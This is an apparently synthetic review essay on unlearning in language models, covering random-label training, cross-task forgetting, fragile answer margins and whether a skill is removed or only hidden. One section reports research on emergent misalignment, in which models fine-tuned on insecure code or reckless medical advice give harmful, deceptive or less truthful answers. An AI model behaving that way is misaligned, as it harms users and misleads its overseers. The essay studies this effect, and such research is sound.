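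Memorization can't explain these losses, because the training didn't include these questions. Task-specific forgetting can't explain them either, because by definition it leaves other tasks unaffected. A randomizing rule, or general damage that affects fragile skills most, therefore explains the grid better. Either is a problem for a developer who wants to remove one skill, because that skill may survive while an unrelated one breaks.

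The stopping rule may exaggerate part of this pattern. Noise from commonsense tasks generally disrupted other tasks the most. But the model tended to resist forgetting the commonsense tasks themselves, so training on them probably ran for the full 100 passes, while training on RTE ended when accuracy reached 50%. If the rule also applied to the cross-task runs, the model trained longer on commonsense noise, which gave that noise more opportunity to disrupt other tasks.

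The forget ratio on a tested task compares the model with one trained on correct answers to that task. The paper doesn't specify which correct answers the model itself had seen in these runs. If the researchers fine-tuned it only on the task that later supplied the noise, it was already worse at the tested task before it trained on noise, and the ratio would include that difference as forgetting.

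A useful control would be to train on correct answers to one task and test on another, since ordinary training can also sharply reduce accuracy on other tasks. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of learning a new one. One pass through half of the old task's data then brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%.

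### Flipped labels and other models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with flipped labels to check that the results don't depend on random ones. The lowest achievable accuracy is then 1 − *a*, so the denominator of the forget ratio becomes *a* − (1 − *a*). The same tasks were still hard to make the model forget.

This makes it less likely that the resistant tasks only needed a stronger training signal. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the average output error is 0.4 with random labels and 0.9 with flipped ones, so the signal from flipped labels was more than twice as strong and always in the same direction.

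GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-2 (124 million) learned the tasks less well but showed broadly the same pattern. The evidence from GPT-2 is probably the weaker of the two because the forget ratio becomes unstable when a model is barely better than chance. If a model reaches only 55% accuracy after fine-tuning, a two-point change in its later accuracy changes the ratio by 0.4.

### What predicts forgetting

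Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, and found no consistent relationship between difficulty and which tasks the model forgot. For example, the model forgot ARC Challenge more than ARC Easy, even though ARC Challenge is harder.

Confidence is the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one before noise training. The researchers expected a confident model to need larger changes before its answers became random. The arithmetic supports this expectation, since raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the answer gap that training must close, from 2.2 to 4.6, but raises the average push from random labels only from 0.4 to 0.49.

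The paper is inconsistent about whether the data support this. According to the abstract, confidence weakly predicts forgetting, and the results section calls it partially predictive, but in the conclusion Zhang and colleagues write that it is not predictive. Zhang's 2025 master's thesis, which has the same title, repeats the abstract's claim. With 19 tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant by the usual test, so "weakly predictive" and "not predictive" could both describe the same data. Relying on confidence as a predictor would be unwise.

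The paper is more consistent about the variance of the hidden activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each question and added up their variance across the task. This measurement comes from the second-to-last layer according to the text, but the fifth-to-last according to a caption. The model forgot more on tasks where the variance was low. This fits the similarity formula if questions with similar activations also depend on many of the same weights. Developers can also measure this variance without knowing the correct answers.

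None of these measures predicted which individual examples the model would forget. However, when the researchers trained the model on correct answers again, the examples it relearned early tended weakly to be the ones it had forgotten late. They counted an example as forgotten in the first pass where the probability of the correct answer dropped to 0.6 or below, and as relearned when that probability rose back to at least 0.6.

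Confidence did not predict forgetting for individual examples, though it should have if a larger initial answer gap explained why some examples take longer to forget and less time to relearn. The analysis left out examples that the model never forgot or never relearned, which may hide part of the relationship.

For this second round, the researchers had to lower the learning rate to 0.00003, a hundredth of its original value, to keep the model from learning all the examples in a single pass. Such fast relearning is more likely if the model had stopped using the skill than if it had lost it.

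### Do shared answer words explain the pattern?

BoolQ and RTE use the same two words for every question, while each question in ARC Easy and SciQ has its own answers. Perhaps noise carries over only when the answer words are the same. The similarity formula makes this idea precise. In the output layer, every word *v* has its own list of weights *u*ᵥ, and its logit is *u*ᵥ · *h*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) are the activations just before that layer. For one-word answers, the answer gap is therefore

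*g*(*x*) = (*u*_correct − *u*_wrong) · *h*(*x*)

If two questions have the same pair of answer words, the output layer adds 2*h*(*x*) · *h*(*x*′) to their gradient similarity when the same word is correct for both, and −2*h*(*x*) · *h*(*x*′) when the correct words differ. If they share no answer words, it adds nothing. After fine-tuning, questions with the same answer should also have more similar activations than questions with different answers. Training on random answers to some yes/no questions would then shrink the gap on the rest, while training on random answers to one ARC question would not affect another through this layer.

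The results don't support this. After noise training with 1,000 examples, the model averaged 64.5% both on the 13 tasks with fixed answers and on the six tasks where each question has its own answers. It still scored 80% on MRPC, 79% on MultiNLI and 97% on WNLI, which have fixed answers, but fell to 50% on COPA and ARC Challenge, which don't. These averages don't adjust for the model's starting scores, so the answer words could still have a small effect, but that effect can't explain the main pattern.

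The cross-task results are also hard to reconcile with the idea. Training on random answers to science questions disrupted performance on entailment tasks, even though the answer words for those tasks hardly ever occur among the science answers. The disruption must therefore have come through the earlier layers.

Answer format can matter more when training also rewards a model for keeping another skill. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make models learn one dataset while forgetting another. When the dataset to learn was GSM8K, which asks for a number, and the dataset to forget was multiple-choice, the model often stopped giving multiple-choice answers at all, which also hurt its performance on other multiple-choice tasks. The format was the easiest way to tell the two datasets apart. Zhang and colleagues had no retain set, so their model had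 no such difference to learn from.

### Later attempts to remove a whole skill

No one appears to have replicated the random-answer experiment on a newer model. Later studies of skills use other methods, but they show that a more selective result is possible.

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) suppressed a language model's skills in mathematics, Python coding and individual languages without training it. For mathematics, they ran a set of problems through the model and recorded the activations in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They calculated each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, then drew a box spanning μ ± ασ, where α sets the width. If the activations for a new query fall inside the box, the system stops and returns "Your query is not valid."

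In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, boxes with α between 15 and 20 contained nearly all the mathematics queries and none of the coding queries. For most of the skills tested, the method cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. The model behaves as if it had forgotten only the target skill, although its weights are unchanged and the skill is only blocked.

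The result is also relevant to the spillover in the older experiment. Noise can spread between science and entailment even if the model doesn't confuse the two. A language model's activations can separate one skill from another very well, but training on noise alone does not train the model to use that difference.

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, made Llama 3 8B less toxic by changing its weights. They prompted the model to produce toxic text, trained a small set of additional weights on that text, and subtracted these weights from the model. They then trained another set on material the model should keep, and added that set to the model. On difficult prompts, the share of toxic outputs fell from 36.5% to 4.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.21 to 7.55.

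A version that subtracted weights trained on toxic text from outside sources reached 8.7%, but perplexity rose to 10.41. The two versions differed in more than their data, so the data may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the comparison suggests that a sample of a skill works better if it matches what the model itself would produce. A thousand questions from a published test may be a poor sample in this sense.

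### Does forgetting reach other questions about the same fact?

Facts allow a stricter test of memorization than skills do, because researchers can ask about the same fact in several ways. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote two sets of questions about them. They trained OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B to forget one set and tested the models on both.

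Gradient difference and negative preference optimization (NPO) both lower the probability of the correct answers instead of adding noise. Gradient difference does this directly while training normally on a retain set. NPO treats the correct answers as unwanted outputs, and here it also uses a retain set. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after training on the first set, with accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU for comparison.

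| Model, papers and method | Questions used in training | Other questions about the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, medicine, gradient difference | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 59 → 57 |
| Llama, medicine, gradient difference | 72 → 56 | 56 → 56 | 65 → 64 |
| Llama, medicine, NPO | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
| Llama, retracted papers, NPO | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

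Under gradient difference, the models mostly learned to get particular questions wrong, which is close to pure memorization. With NPO, Llama's forgetting reached the other questions, but its MMLU score also fell by 14 to 17 points. The loss extended beyond the claims but didn't affect everything. In the medical case, accuracy on retained questions about other details of the same papers rose from 83% to 94%, and the score on a separate science test hardly changed.

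Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found that the outcome depends heavily on the training questions. They tried to make Llama 3.2 3B forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, the 1986 loss of an American space shuttle. Direct questions name the disaster and ask for a fact about it, reverse questions give the fact and ask for the event, and indirect questions describe the event without naming it. The researchers counted a fact as known if the model revealed it under any phrasing.

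After a model was trained with RMU on an existing dataset, only 4% of the facts could be recovered with direct questions, but 80% could be recovered with direct and indirect questions together, and 100% with reverse questions. After training with NPO, the figures were 16% with direct questions and 92% with reverse questions. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the training data and chose the retain set more carefully, NPO's figure for reverse questions fell from 92% to 0%. Its figure for direct and indirect questions together also fell, from 28% to 12%, even though the training data contained no indirect questions. The same changes hardly improved RMU's results.

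The same models that forgot too little also lost knowledge they should have kept. One set of test questions had the same form as the forgotten ones but covered unrelated matters, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. After gradient difference on the existing dataset, accuracy on these questions fell from 36% to 6%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%. Accuracy across all the retained questions was 45% with the better training data, compared with 24% with the existing dataset and 51% for the original model.

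These results suggest that, for the developer with a thousand science questions, the choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. If all the questions share one layout, the model might learn to fail on that layout, whatever the subject, and still be able to give the same facts when asked in a different way.

### Why some facts are harder to remove

Pretraining may partly explain why common sense and science resist unlearning. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to give wrong answers to questions about these people. In one model, accuracy on questions about a person's employer fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a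 biography, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent ones.

The larger models kept more of the biographies while answering the questions just as poorly. Accuracy on questions about other people also dropped by 25%, compared with 10% for completing their biographies. Apparently, the training damaged question answering more than the stored facts, and the damage spread to questions about other people because they had the same form.

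The researchers found the same effect of frequency in OLMo 7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital occur close together in that text, and the frequent pairs were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped answering questions about frequent pairs correctly, it could still judge almost perfectly whether a proposed answer was true.

School science and everyday physics appear throughout a model's pretraining text in many wordings. The entailment tasks require a judgment in a format that ordinary text rarely contains, so the model may have learned much of that skill from fine-tuning. This would explain why training on random answers made the model forget less of ARC Easy than of RTE. It's only a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often such material appears in the pretraining text, and it doesn't explain the high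 scores on MRPC and MultiNLI.

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network to find why some examples are harder to unlearn than others. They identified each example's circuit, the set of connections that contribute most to the model's answer. Examples that were easy to unlearn mostly used short pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard ones used longer pathways that reached the later layers.

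From this they built a score that compares an example's circuit with a typical easy circuit and a typical hard one. If *s*_E and *s*_H are the two similarities, the difficulty is

(1 − *s*_E) / ((1 − *s*_E) + (1 − *s*_H))

which is 0 for an example that matches the easy circuit and 1 for one that matches the hard circuit. On a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, they used the score to choose new forget sets. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 57.8 on the standard forget set, 43.7 on the hard one and 61.1 on the easy one.

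Zhang and colleagues found no predictor for individual examples, so the score from Cheng and colleagues looks like progress, though a developer would have to do some unlearning first to compute it. Cheng and colleagues chose the typical easy and hard examples by running an unlearning method and checking which ones it removed, so the score extends known results to similar examples. It also concerns facts that a model memorized from a small dataset, and nobody seems to have tested it on a skill such as judging entailment.

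## Whether the model learns a general habit of answering at random

Noise on science questions lowered Llama 2's accuracy on entailment tasks, which neither memorization nor task-specific forgetting can explain. A randomizing rule might. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Training on random answers to one task lowers accuracy on other tasks.
2. The new errors are random, so the model hasn't just started to answer "no" to everything.
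3. Nothing simpler than a learned rule explains these errors.

The cross-task results support the first premise, but they come from only one model, and the stopping rule may exaggerate the pattern. The other two premises are much less certain.

### Are the new errors random?

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the model produces random labels on entailment tasks, but their cross-task results are based only on accuracy. A model could score 50% by giving each label even odds, by always answering "no", or by giving confident answers that are right half the time.

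Two more measurements, entropy and answer bias, would distinguish these cases. Entropy is about 0.69 when two answers are equally likely, and answer bias compares how often the model answers "yes" with how often "yes" is correct. The paper's main text reports neither, so the second premise is untested.

### Training a model to spread its choices

There is good evidence that a habit of spreading probability evenly can carry over to new tasks. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tried to create such a habit because chatbots are bad at making random choices. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Gemma and Llama 2 each gave five a probability of over 60%.

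The training used the cross-entropy loss on a whole distribution of answers. For numbers, this is the same as the uniform target described earlier. Nobody can list every valid name, so the target for names was a sample of 200. Training ran for at most 50 steps and changed a small set of added weights, equal to less than 0.1% of the model.

Researchers tested whether the habit of answering at random carried over to new tasks. They used six tasks: choosing names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations. They trained each model on five of the tasks and measured the entropy of its answers on the sixth, leaving out each task in turn.

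| Task left out of training | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3.20 | 5.03 | 3.24 | 5.57 |
| Countries | 1.58 | 2.59 | 1.19 | 2.73 |
| Fruits | 1.96 | 2.82 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Dates | 1.82 | 2.71 | 1.47 | 2.81 |
| Numbers | 1.28 | 2.65 | 0.91 | 2.70 |
| Occupations | 1.59 | 3.40 | 3.21 | 4.68 |

Entropy rose on every task. For numbers, Llama 2's entropy rose from the equivalent of an even choice among two or three options to that of an even choice among about 15. The paper lists the same entropies for a third model, Mistral, as for Llama 2, which must be a mistake. Mistral did give more varied answers on five of the six tasks, and about the same variety on dates.

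Training on all six tasks also made Llama 2's output more varied on a longer task, writing short biographies of fictional people. In 1,000 biographies, the number of people called Evelyn fell from 284 to 11, and the number born in 1985 fell from 764 to 211.

Most of the prompts asked for a random choice, so the models may have learned to follow that instruction better. The sample prompt for occupations is an exception, because it only asks for an occupation that starts with "A". The prompts also had many acceptable answers. On MT-Bench, a test of writing and reasoning, the trained models scored about the same as before. So the experiment shows that training a model to choose evenly on some open-ended questions can make it choose more evenly on others, but not that it makes the model answer at random when a question has one right answer.

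### Newer results on sampling

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to sample from distributions described in the prompt. When the prompt described a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after.

The training set had 80 distributions from five families, such as binomial and Poisson distributions, and the main test had 100 from five other families. The researchers measured error as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities) minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance. The median error on the new families fell from 0.589 to 0.376 with their reinforcement learning method and to 0.406 with supervised training on the cross-entropy loss.

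The two methods therefore taught the model to sample about equally well on new families, but they affected its other abilities very differently:

| Model | Error on new families | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Supervised cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |

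If the habit of sampling had itself hurt the model's knowledge, both methods should have lowered MMLU, but only the supervised run did. The more likely cause is how that run changed the weights. It used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and Arabi and colleagues attribute the losses partly to this recipe. Lost accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the habit, since a model can learn it without losing accuracy.

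In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on just one distribution, a geometric distribution with a success probability of 0.551. The model largely ignored the probability stated in the prompt. It sampled well when the stated value was close to 0.551, but at 0.155 its error was 0.44. A model trained on 16 geometric distributions had errors between 0.02 and 0.11 over the whole range. Training on the single distribution also reduced the error on a new family with a similar shape from 0.606 to 0.119, but slightly increased it on two other new families.

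The developer with the coin flips also uses one target distribution, even odds, for every question, so nothing in the training teaches the model when even odds are appropriate. The comparison is loose, because the single distribution in the other case came with a single prompt, while the developer uses a thousand different questions.

### What models do with unfamiliar questions

A habit can also depend on whether the model knows the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues mainly used. They fine-tuned it on four-option questions from MMLU, half familiar and half unfamiliar. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct answer a probability below about 70%.

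The training set had two versions. In both, the answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In one version, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly. In the other, half were B and half were C.

A model that can't tell which unfamiliar question has which answer minimizes its loss by giving every unfamiliar question the same probabilities, equal to each letter's share of the answers. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". Its loss is ln 4 (1.386) in the first version and ln 2 (0.693) in the second.

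The models behaved as predicted on new questions. On familiar ones, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved toward an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's answers moved toward an even split between B and C.

In a related experiment on short factual questions from TriviaQA, one model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and to answer the rest correctly. It later said "I don't know" mostly when a question was unfamiliar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned regardless of whether the question was familiar. It later said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

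These results suggest a weaker version of the randomizing rule, in which the model answers at random when its confidence is low and otherwise answers normally. This would fit the cross-task pattern if Llama 2 had high confidence on the science questions and low confidence on entailment.

But Kang and colleagues used a different training signal, under which the model could lower its loss by treating familiar questions differently from unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues used random answers for every question, so a model that answered the familiar ones normally would still have had a high loss on them. Their setup is closer to that of the second TriviaQA model, whose habit did not depend on familiarity. If Llama 2 learned to guess only when unsure, something other than the loss must have limited its guessing to those cases.

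### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have found other cases in which training on one kind of example changes a model's behaviour widely. The best known is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that this effect is real but less common than it seemed. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. The models then completed sentences, including one about what they would do after a betrayal, and another language model scored the completions for signs of misalignment. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and only those two consistently did worse after insecure code than after secure code. Both had more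 than 200 billion weights, compared with 7 billion in the largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The broad change also appeared late, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Training on reckless medical advice instead lowered the alignment scores of all 12 models, but the alignment questions were closer to that training material. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

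A habit can spread to other tasks even when the training data contains nothing bad. Shi, Kou and Zhou (*InstructReplay*, 2026) trained three small chat models on 9,600 questions with short factual answers. The models' accuracy on four tests that required a written answer fell by 35 points on average, and the median reply on one of these tests shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

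The models had mostly stopped giving long answers. Accuracy on MMLU changed by only 0.4 points because the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options, which didn't require the model to write anything. When the researchers also trained the models on their own earlier replies to general instructions, the average drop in score across all five tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4.

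A tendency to write short replies doesn't explain the cross-task losses, since Zhang and colleagues also compared the probabilities of fixed options, which such a tendency would hardly have affected. The MMLU result also shows that fine-tuning can drastically change a model's behaviour without affecting its choice between options, at least on general-knowledge questions.

### Why systematic wrong answers differ from noise

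Unlike coin flips, insecure code and short replies follow a pattern that holds from one example to the next. Training on each insecure program pushes the model further toward insecure code, and a broader trait such as carelessness or deception may lower the loss on all of these programs.

A model can generalize a completely arbitrary pattern to new cases. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They trained models on statements such as "Paris has the crab", without mentioning continents, and asked about places not in the training data. A model that answers "crab" for Munich must be using what it learned about continents before this training.

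Across 70 relations, the 11 models learned every training example perfectly but varied greatly in how well they handled new ones. They did better on new examples when a linear probe could easily read the original relation from the pretrained model's activations, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. When the relation was hard to read, the model memorized the examples.

Even the models' mistakes had structure. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated "zebra" back to "Asia" and checked whether the probe made similar mistakes. The translated errors were more often among the probe's top answers than among the original model's.

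Redrawn coin flips have no such structure. The only trait all the examples reinforce is even odds, so although emergent misalignment and the animal labels show that narrow training can have wide effects, they provide little evidence about whether this training does. A randomizing rule could spread to other tasks only through the shared answering mechanism suggested earlier.

### Science questions are the hardest case for a universal rule

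The model did not also fail on new science questions, which is strong evidence that it had not learned to answer every two-option question at random.

The results also count against many narrower rules. A rule that depends on the question's layout, subject or kind of answer should affect new science questions first, because they share all of these with the training questions, while entailment questions share fewer. The only rules that fit the results apply to entailment but somehow not to the questions most like those used in training.

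A defender of the rule could reply that the results measure only accuracy. Suppose the rule divides every answer gap by 20. A science question with a gap of 4.6 starts with a probability of 0.99 for the correct answer and ends with a gap of 0.23 and a probability of 0.56. That is close to even odds, but evaluators still count the answer as correct. An entailment question with a gap of 0.4 ends at 0.02, which any small disturbance could reverse. The model would score well on science and badly on entailment even though the same rule applied to both.

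This reply could be right, but nobody has published the probabilities needed to support it. It also assumes that entailment questions have smaller gaps to begin with, and if they do, the rule may not be needed.

### The explanation from fragile margins

According to the fragility explanation, some tasks have small answer gaps that almost any change to the weights can push below zero, and the noise matters only because it changes the weights.

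Suppose training raises the logit of "no" by 1 on every yes/no question. On a task where the logits of "yes" and "no" differ by 0.5, the model now always answers "no" and scores 50% if the correct answers are balanced. On a task where they differ by 4, its answers don't change. The model has only learned a bias toward "no", even though its 50% on the first task is the score random guessing would give.

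Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied how such gaps change when a model trains on something else. They define a fact's margin as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. When there are two one-word options, the margin equals the answer gap. A model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

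In one version of the experiment, a model learned 320 invented associations and then 128 new ones. The researchers repeated the second stage up to 32 times from the same starting point, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often the model forgot each of 64 old associations. It forgot some of them even though none of this training used random answers to the old questions.

They also tried a simple rule that uses only the margin. A fact counted as safe if its margin never fell below about 0.67 during one reference run, which means the correct answer was always at least about twice as probable as its closest rival. They chose this cut-off because it was the lowest one consistent with a 5% risk of forgetting in all their earlier experiments.

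In the more detailed predictions, a large margin was not always enough for a fact to survive. A simplified formula for the risk failed in 14 of 112 sets of runs. Every failure involved a fact whose sensitivity to weight changes had shifted during training by at least as much as the fact's distance from the boundary. Most facts with shifts this large still survived. A task can therefore be fragile because its margins are small or because training changes how sensitive they are to weight changes.

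Some tasks may be easier to break than others, which could explain why the tested task mattered more than the source of the noise and why flipped labels affected the same tasks as random ones. Ordinary training can also do similar damage, as it did in the continual learning experiment and in the image classifier that Dolgova and colleagues trained further on the retain set alone.

But fragility from small margins can't alone explain why confidence failed to predict which examples the model forgot, or why training on a task's own noise had such different effects on two entailment tasks, MultiNLI and RTE. Differences in sensitivity could explain this, but no one has measured them, so that explanation is ad hoc for now.

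Fragility still seems the better explanation because it doesn't require a rule that exempts the questions most similar to the training data, and because researchers have already seen ordinary fine-tuning cause comparable losses. The model may still have learned a habit of guessing when unsure, perhaps in addition to having fragile margins.

### Two models with the same scores

A hypothetical model answers every question correctly, with a gap of 0.5 on yes/no entailment questions and 4 on common sense questions whose options are short phrases. Two developers each train a copy of it on random science answers. Afterwards, both copies score 50% on entailment and 100% on common sense.

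One copy, the rule model, has learned a rule to give even odds on yes/no questions. Its remaining gaps between "yes" and "no" on entailment are tiny and unrelated to the correct answer. In the other copy, the damaged model, training has raised the logit of "no" by 2 and changed nothing else.

| Measurement | Rule model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on entailment | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on common sense | 100% | 100% |
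| Share of "no" answers on entailment | About 50% | 100% |
| Average entropy on entailment | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy on new yes/no questions with an original gap of 4 | About 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on entailment after lowering the logit of "no" by 2 | 50% | 100% |

The damaged model gives "no" a probability of 0.82 when "yes" is correct and 0.92 when "no" is correct. These probabilities still depend on the correct answer, so subtracting a constant restores the skill. The rule model needs to relearn how to use its knowledge, or at least to unlearn the rule.

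The difference matters to a developer who tests only entailment and common sense. The rule model will fail on yes/no questions about history, law or medicine, however much it has learned about the subject, while the damaged model will fail only on questions where its original gap was below 2.

A relearning test would not distinguish these two models very well. Training on a few correct entailment answers might remove either the rule or the bias toward "no", and other yes/no tasks would improve in both cases.

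The weight changes may also push some questions toward "yes" and others toward "no", in which case the model could fail without any overall bias. High entropy on entailment is weak evidence of a learned rule of answering at random, because a question with a logit gap of 0.5 already has an entropy of 0.66 nats before any noise training, close to the maximum of 0.69. Tasks that start with large gaps provide better evidence, since such a rule would raise their entropy a lot while small disturbances would barely change it.

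### The experiment that would decide

To separate the rule from fragility, researchers could start several copies of one model from the same weights and train each copy differently:

- on random answers to science questions;
- on correct answers to the same questions;
- on flipped answers to the same questions;
- on unrelated material, such as ordinary text.

Researchers would stop training each copy when its weights had moved the same distance from their starting values, then measure accuracy, entropy and answer bias on every task. The comparison with the copy trained on correct answers is especially useful because its questions have the same subject, layout and answer words as the noisy ones.

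| What to compare | Expected from a randomizing rule | Expected from fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on other tasks | Much larger after random answers than after correct answers or ordinary text | Similar after all kinds of training |
| Entropy on tasks with large gaps | Rises sharply after random answers | Changes little |
| Answer bias on tasks that fail | Small | Often large, and different from run to run |
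| Other tasks after flipped answers | Below chance, if the model learns to invert its answers in general | Around chance on fragile tasks |

The last comparison may be the clearest, since damage alone would rarely push accuracy far below 50% on a balanced test. Zhang and colleagues trained on flipped labels but discuss only the effect on the same task.

Weight changes of equal size can differ in how much they disrupt a network. Random changes would be a poor control, because changing a large network's weights in most directions has almost no effect on its answers. When Su and Zhang tried a few random directions, the margins changed by less than the rounding errors in the computation. The control therefore has to come from real training, ideally with several learning rates and kinds of data. Researchers could also match the copies by how much their predictions change on ordinary text.

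The researchers would also need to test each copy at several points in training, because a single measurement at the end could mix an early change in habits with later damage to the model's representations. Emergent misalignment appeared late in training, but *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly and damages the underlying representations only much later. The study used small language models that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on text from which some of its rules were missing.

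No one appears to have run this experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of insecure and secure code has the right kind of control, but its bad examples are systematic, not random. Zhang and colleagues used noise and a wide range of tasks, but they did not train a copy of the model for equally long on something else. The missing runs would take little compute by current standards, since the original model has only 7 billion weights and each training set has at most 1,000 questions.

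## Whether the skill is removed or only hidden

A model that answers at random after noise training may have lost the skill it needs to answer correctly, or it may still have the skill but no longer show it. If the skill is only hidden, some later change to the model can bring it back without the relearning that a removed skill would require.

### Removal as independence from the answer

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would be different if the truth had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Imagine another world in which it was 1949 and the model learned that instead. If a developer unlearns the fact in both worlds and the resulting weights are not predictably different, the weights contain no trace of the answer. With *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning procedure,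 the condition is

I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When a fact is only hidden, the mutual information is positive even though the model's ordinary answers no longer depend on *Y*.

Nobody can rerun history to measure this, but recovering the answer gives a lower bound. If both years were equally likely and someone with access to the weights can name the right one with probability *a*, then

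I ≥ 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits

At *a* = 0.9, the bound is 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1. In practice, accuracy across many unrelated facts substitutes for accuracy across many worlds. A failed attempt doesn't give a matching upper bound, because the method may have been too weak.

A model with two weights shows how noise training can hide a fact without removing it. Let the logit of "1948" minus the logit of "1949" be *w*₁ + *w*₂. Suppose ordinary training has set the weights to (2, 0) if the truth is 1948 and to (−2, 0) if it is 1949. Training on redrawn coin flips then pushes both weights by the same amount until their sum is zero, which gives (1, −1) in the first case and (−1, 1) in the second. The model now gives even odds in both cases, but the sign of *w*₁ still reveals the answer. If later training resets *w*₂ to 0, the model favours the correct year again.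 Removing the fact would require the weights to be the same in both cases, such as (0, 0). Training on coin flips doesn't push them there, although weight decay would.

Unlike ordinary random labels, labels drawn only from the incorrect answers can add information about the correct answer, as they did in the MNIST experiment.

Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. The definition is hard to extend to skills because, although a founding date could easily have been different, it isn't clear what it would mean for the correct answers to all grammar questions to be different. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests for skills, and these tests differ in what they can show.

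| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple classifier can get the answer from the activations | The information may be in the weights, or in the activations in a more complicated form |
| Activation patching | A network's remaining layers can turn the activations into the answer | The information may be in parts that the researchers did not patch |
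| Retraining on some facts and testing on others | The weights contain facts that the retraining did not supply | The network may hide each fact separately |

### Reading answers from the activations

The probe results are the most direct evidence on noise training itself. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 questions paired with possible answers and recorded the activations in the fifth-to-last layer. They used the true labels from a task's training set to train a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then tested it on new questions. The probe's accuracy was largely the same for the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the model trained on random answers, even on tasks where the model's own answers had fallen to chance.

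Noise training therefore did not destroy the information available from pretraining. The result is weaker evidence about whatever fine-tuning added, because the probe did about as well before fine-tuning as after it.

It is also unclear how much of the skill came from the network and how much from the probe. A science question determines its answer, so a clever enough reader could work out the answer from activations that only preserve the wording. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can learn the task from the network's activations. The network may have worked out whether one sentence follows from another, or it may have computed only some useful features, such as how similar the sentences are, which the probe learned to combine from up to 1,000 labelled examples.

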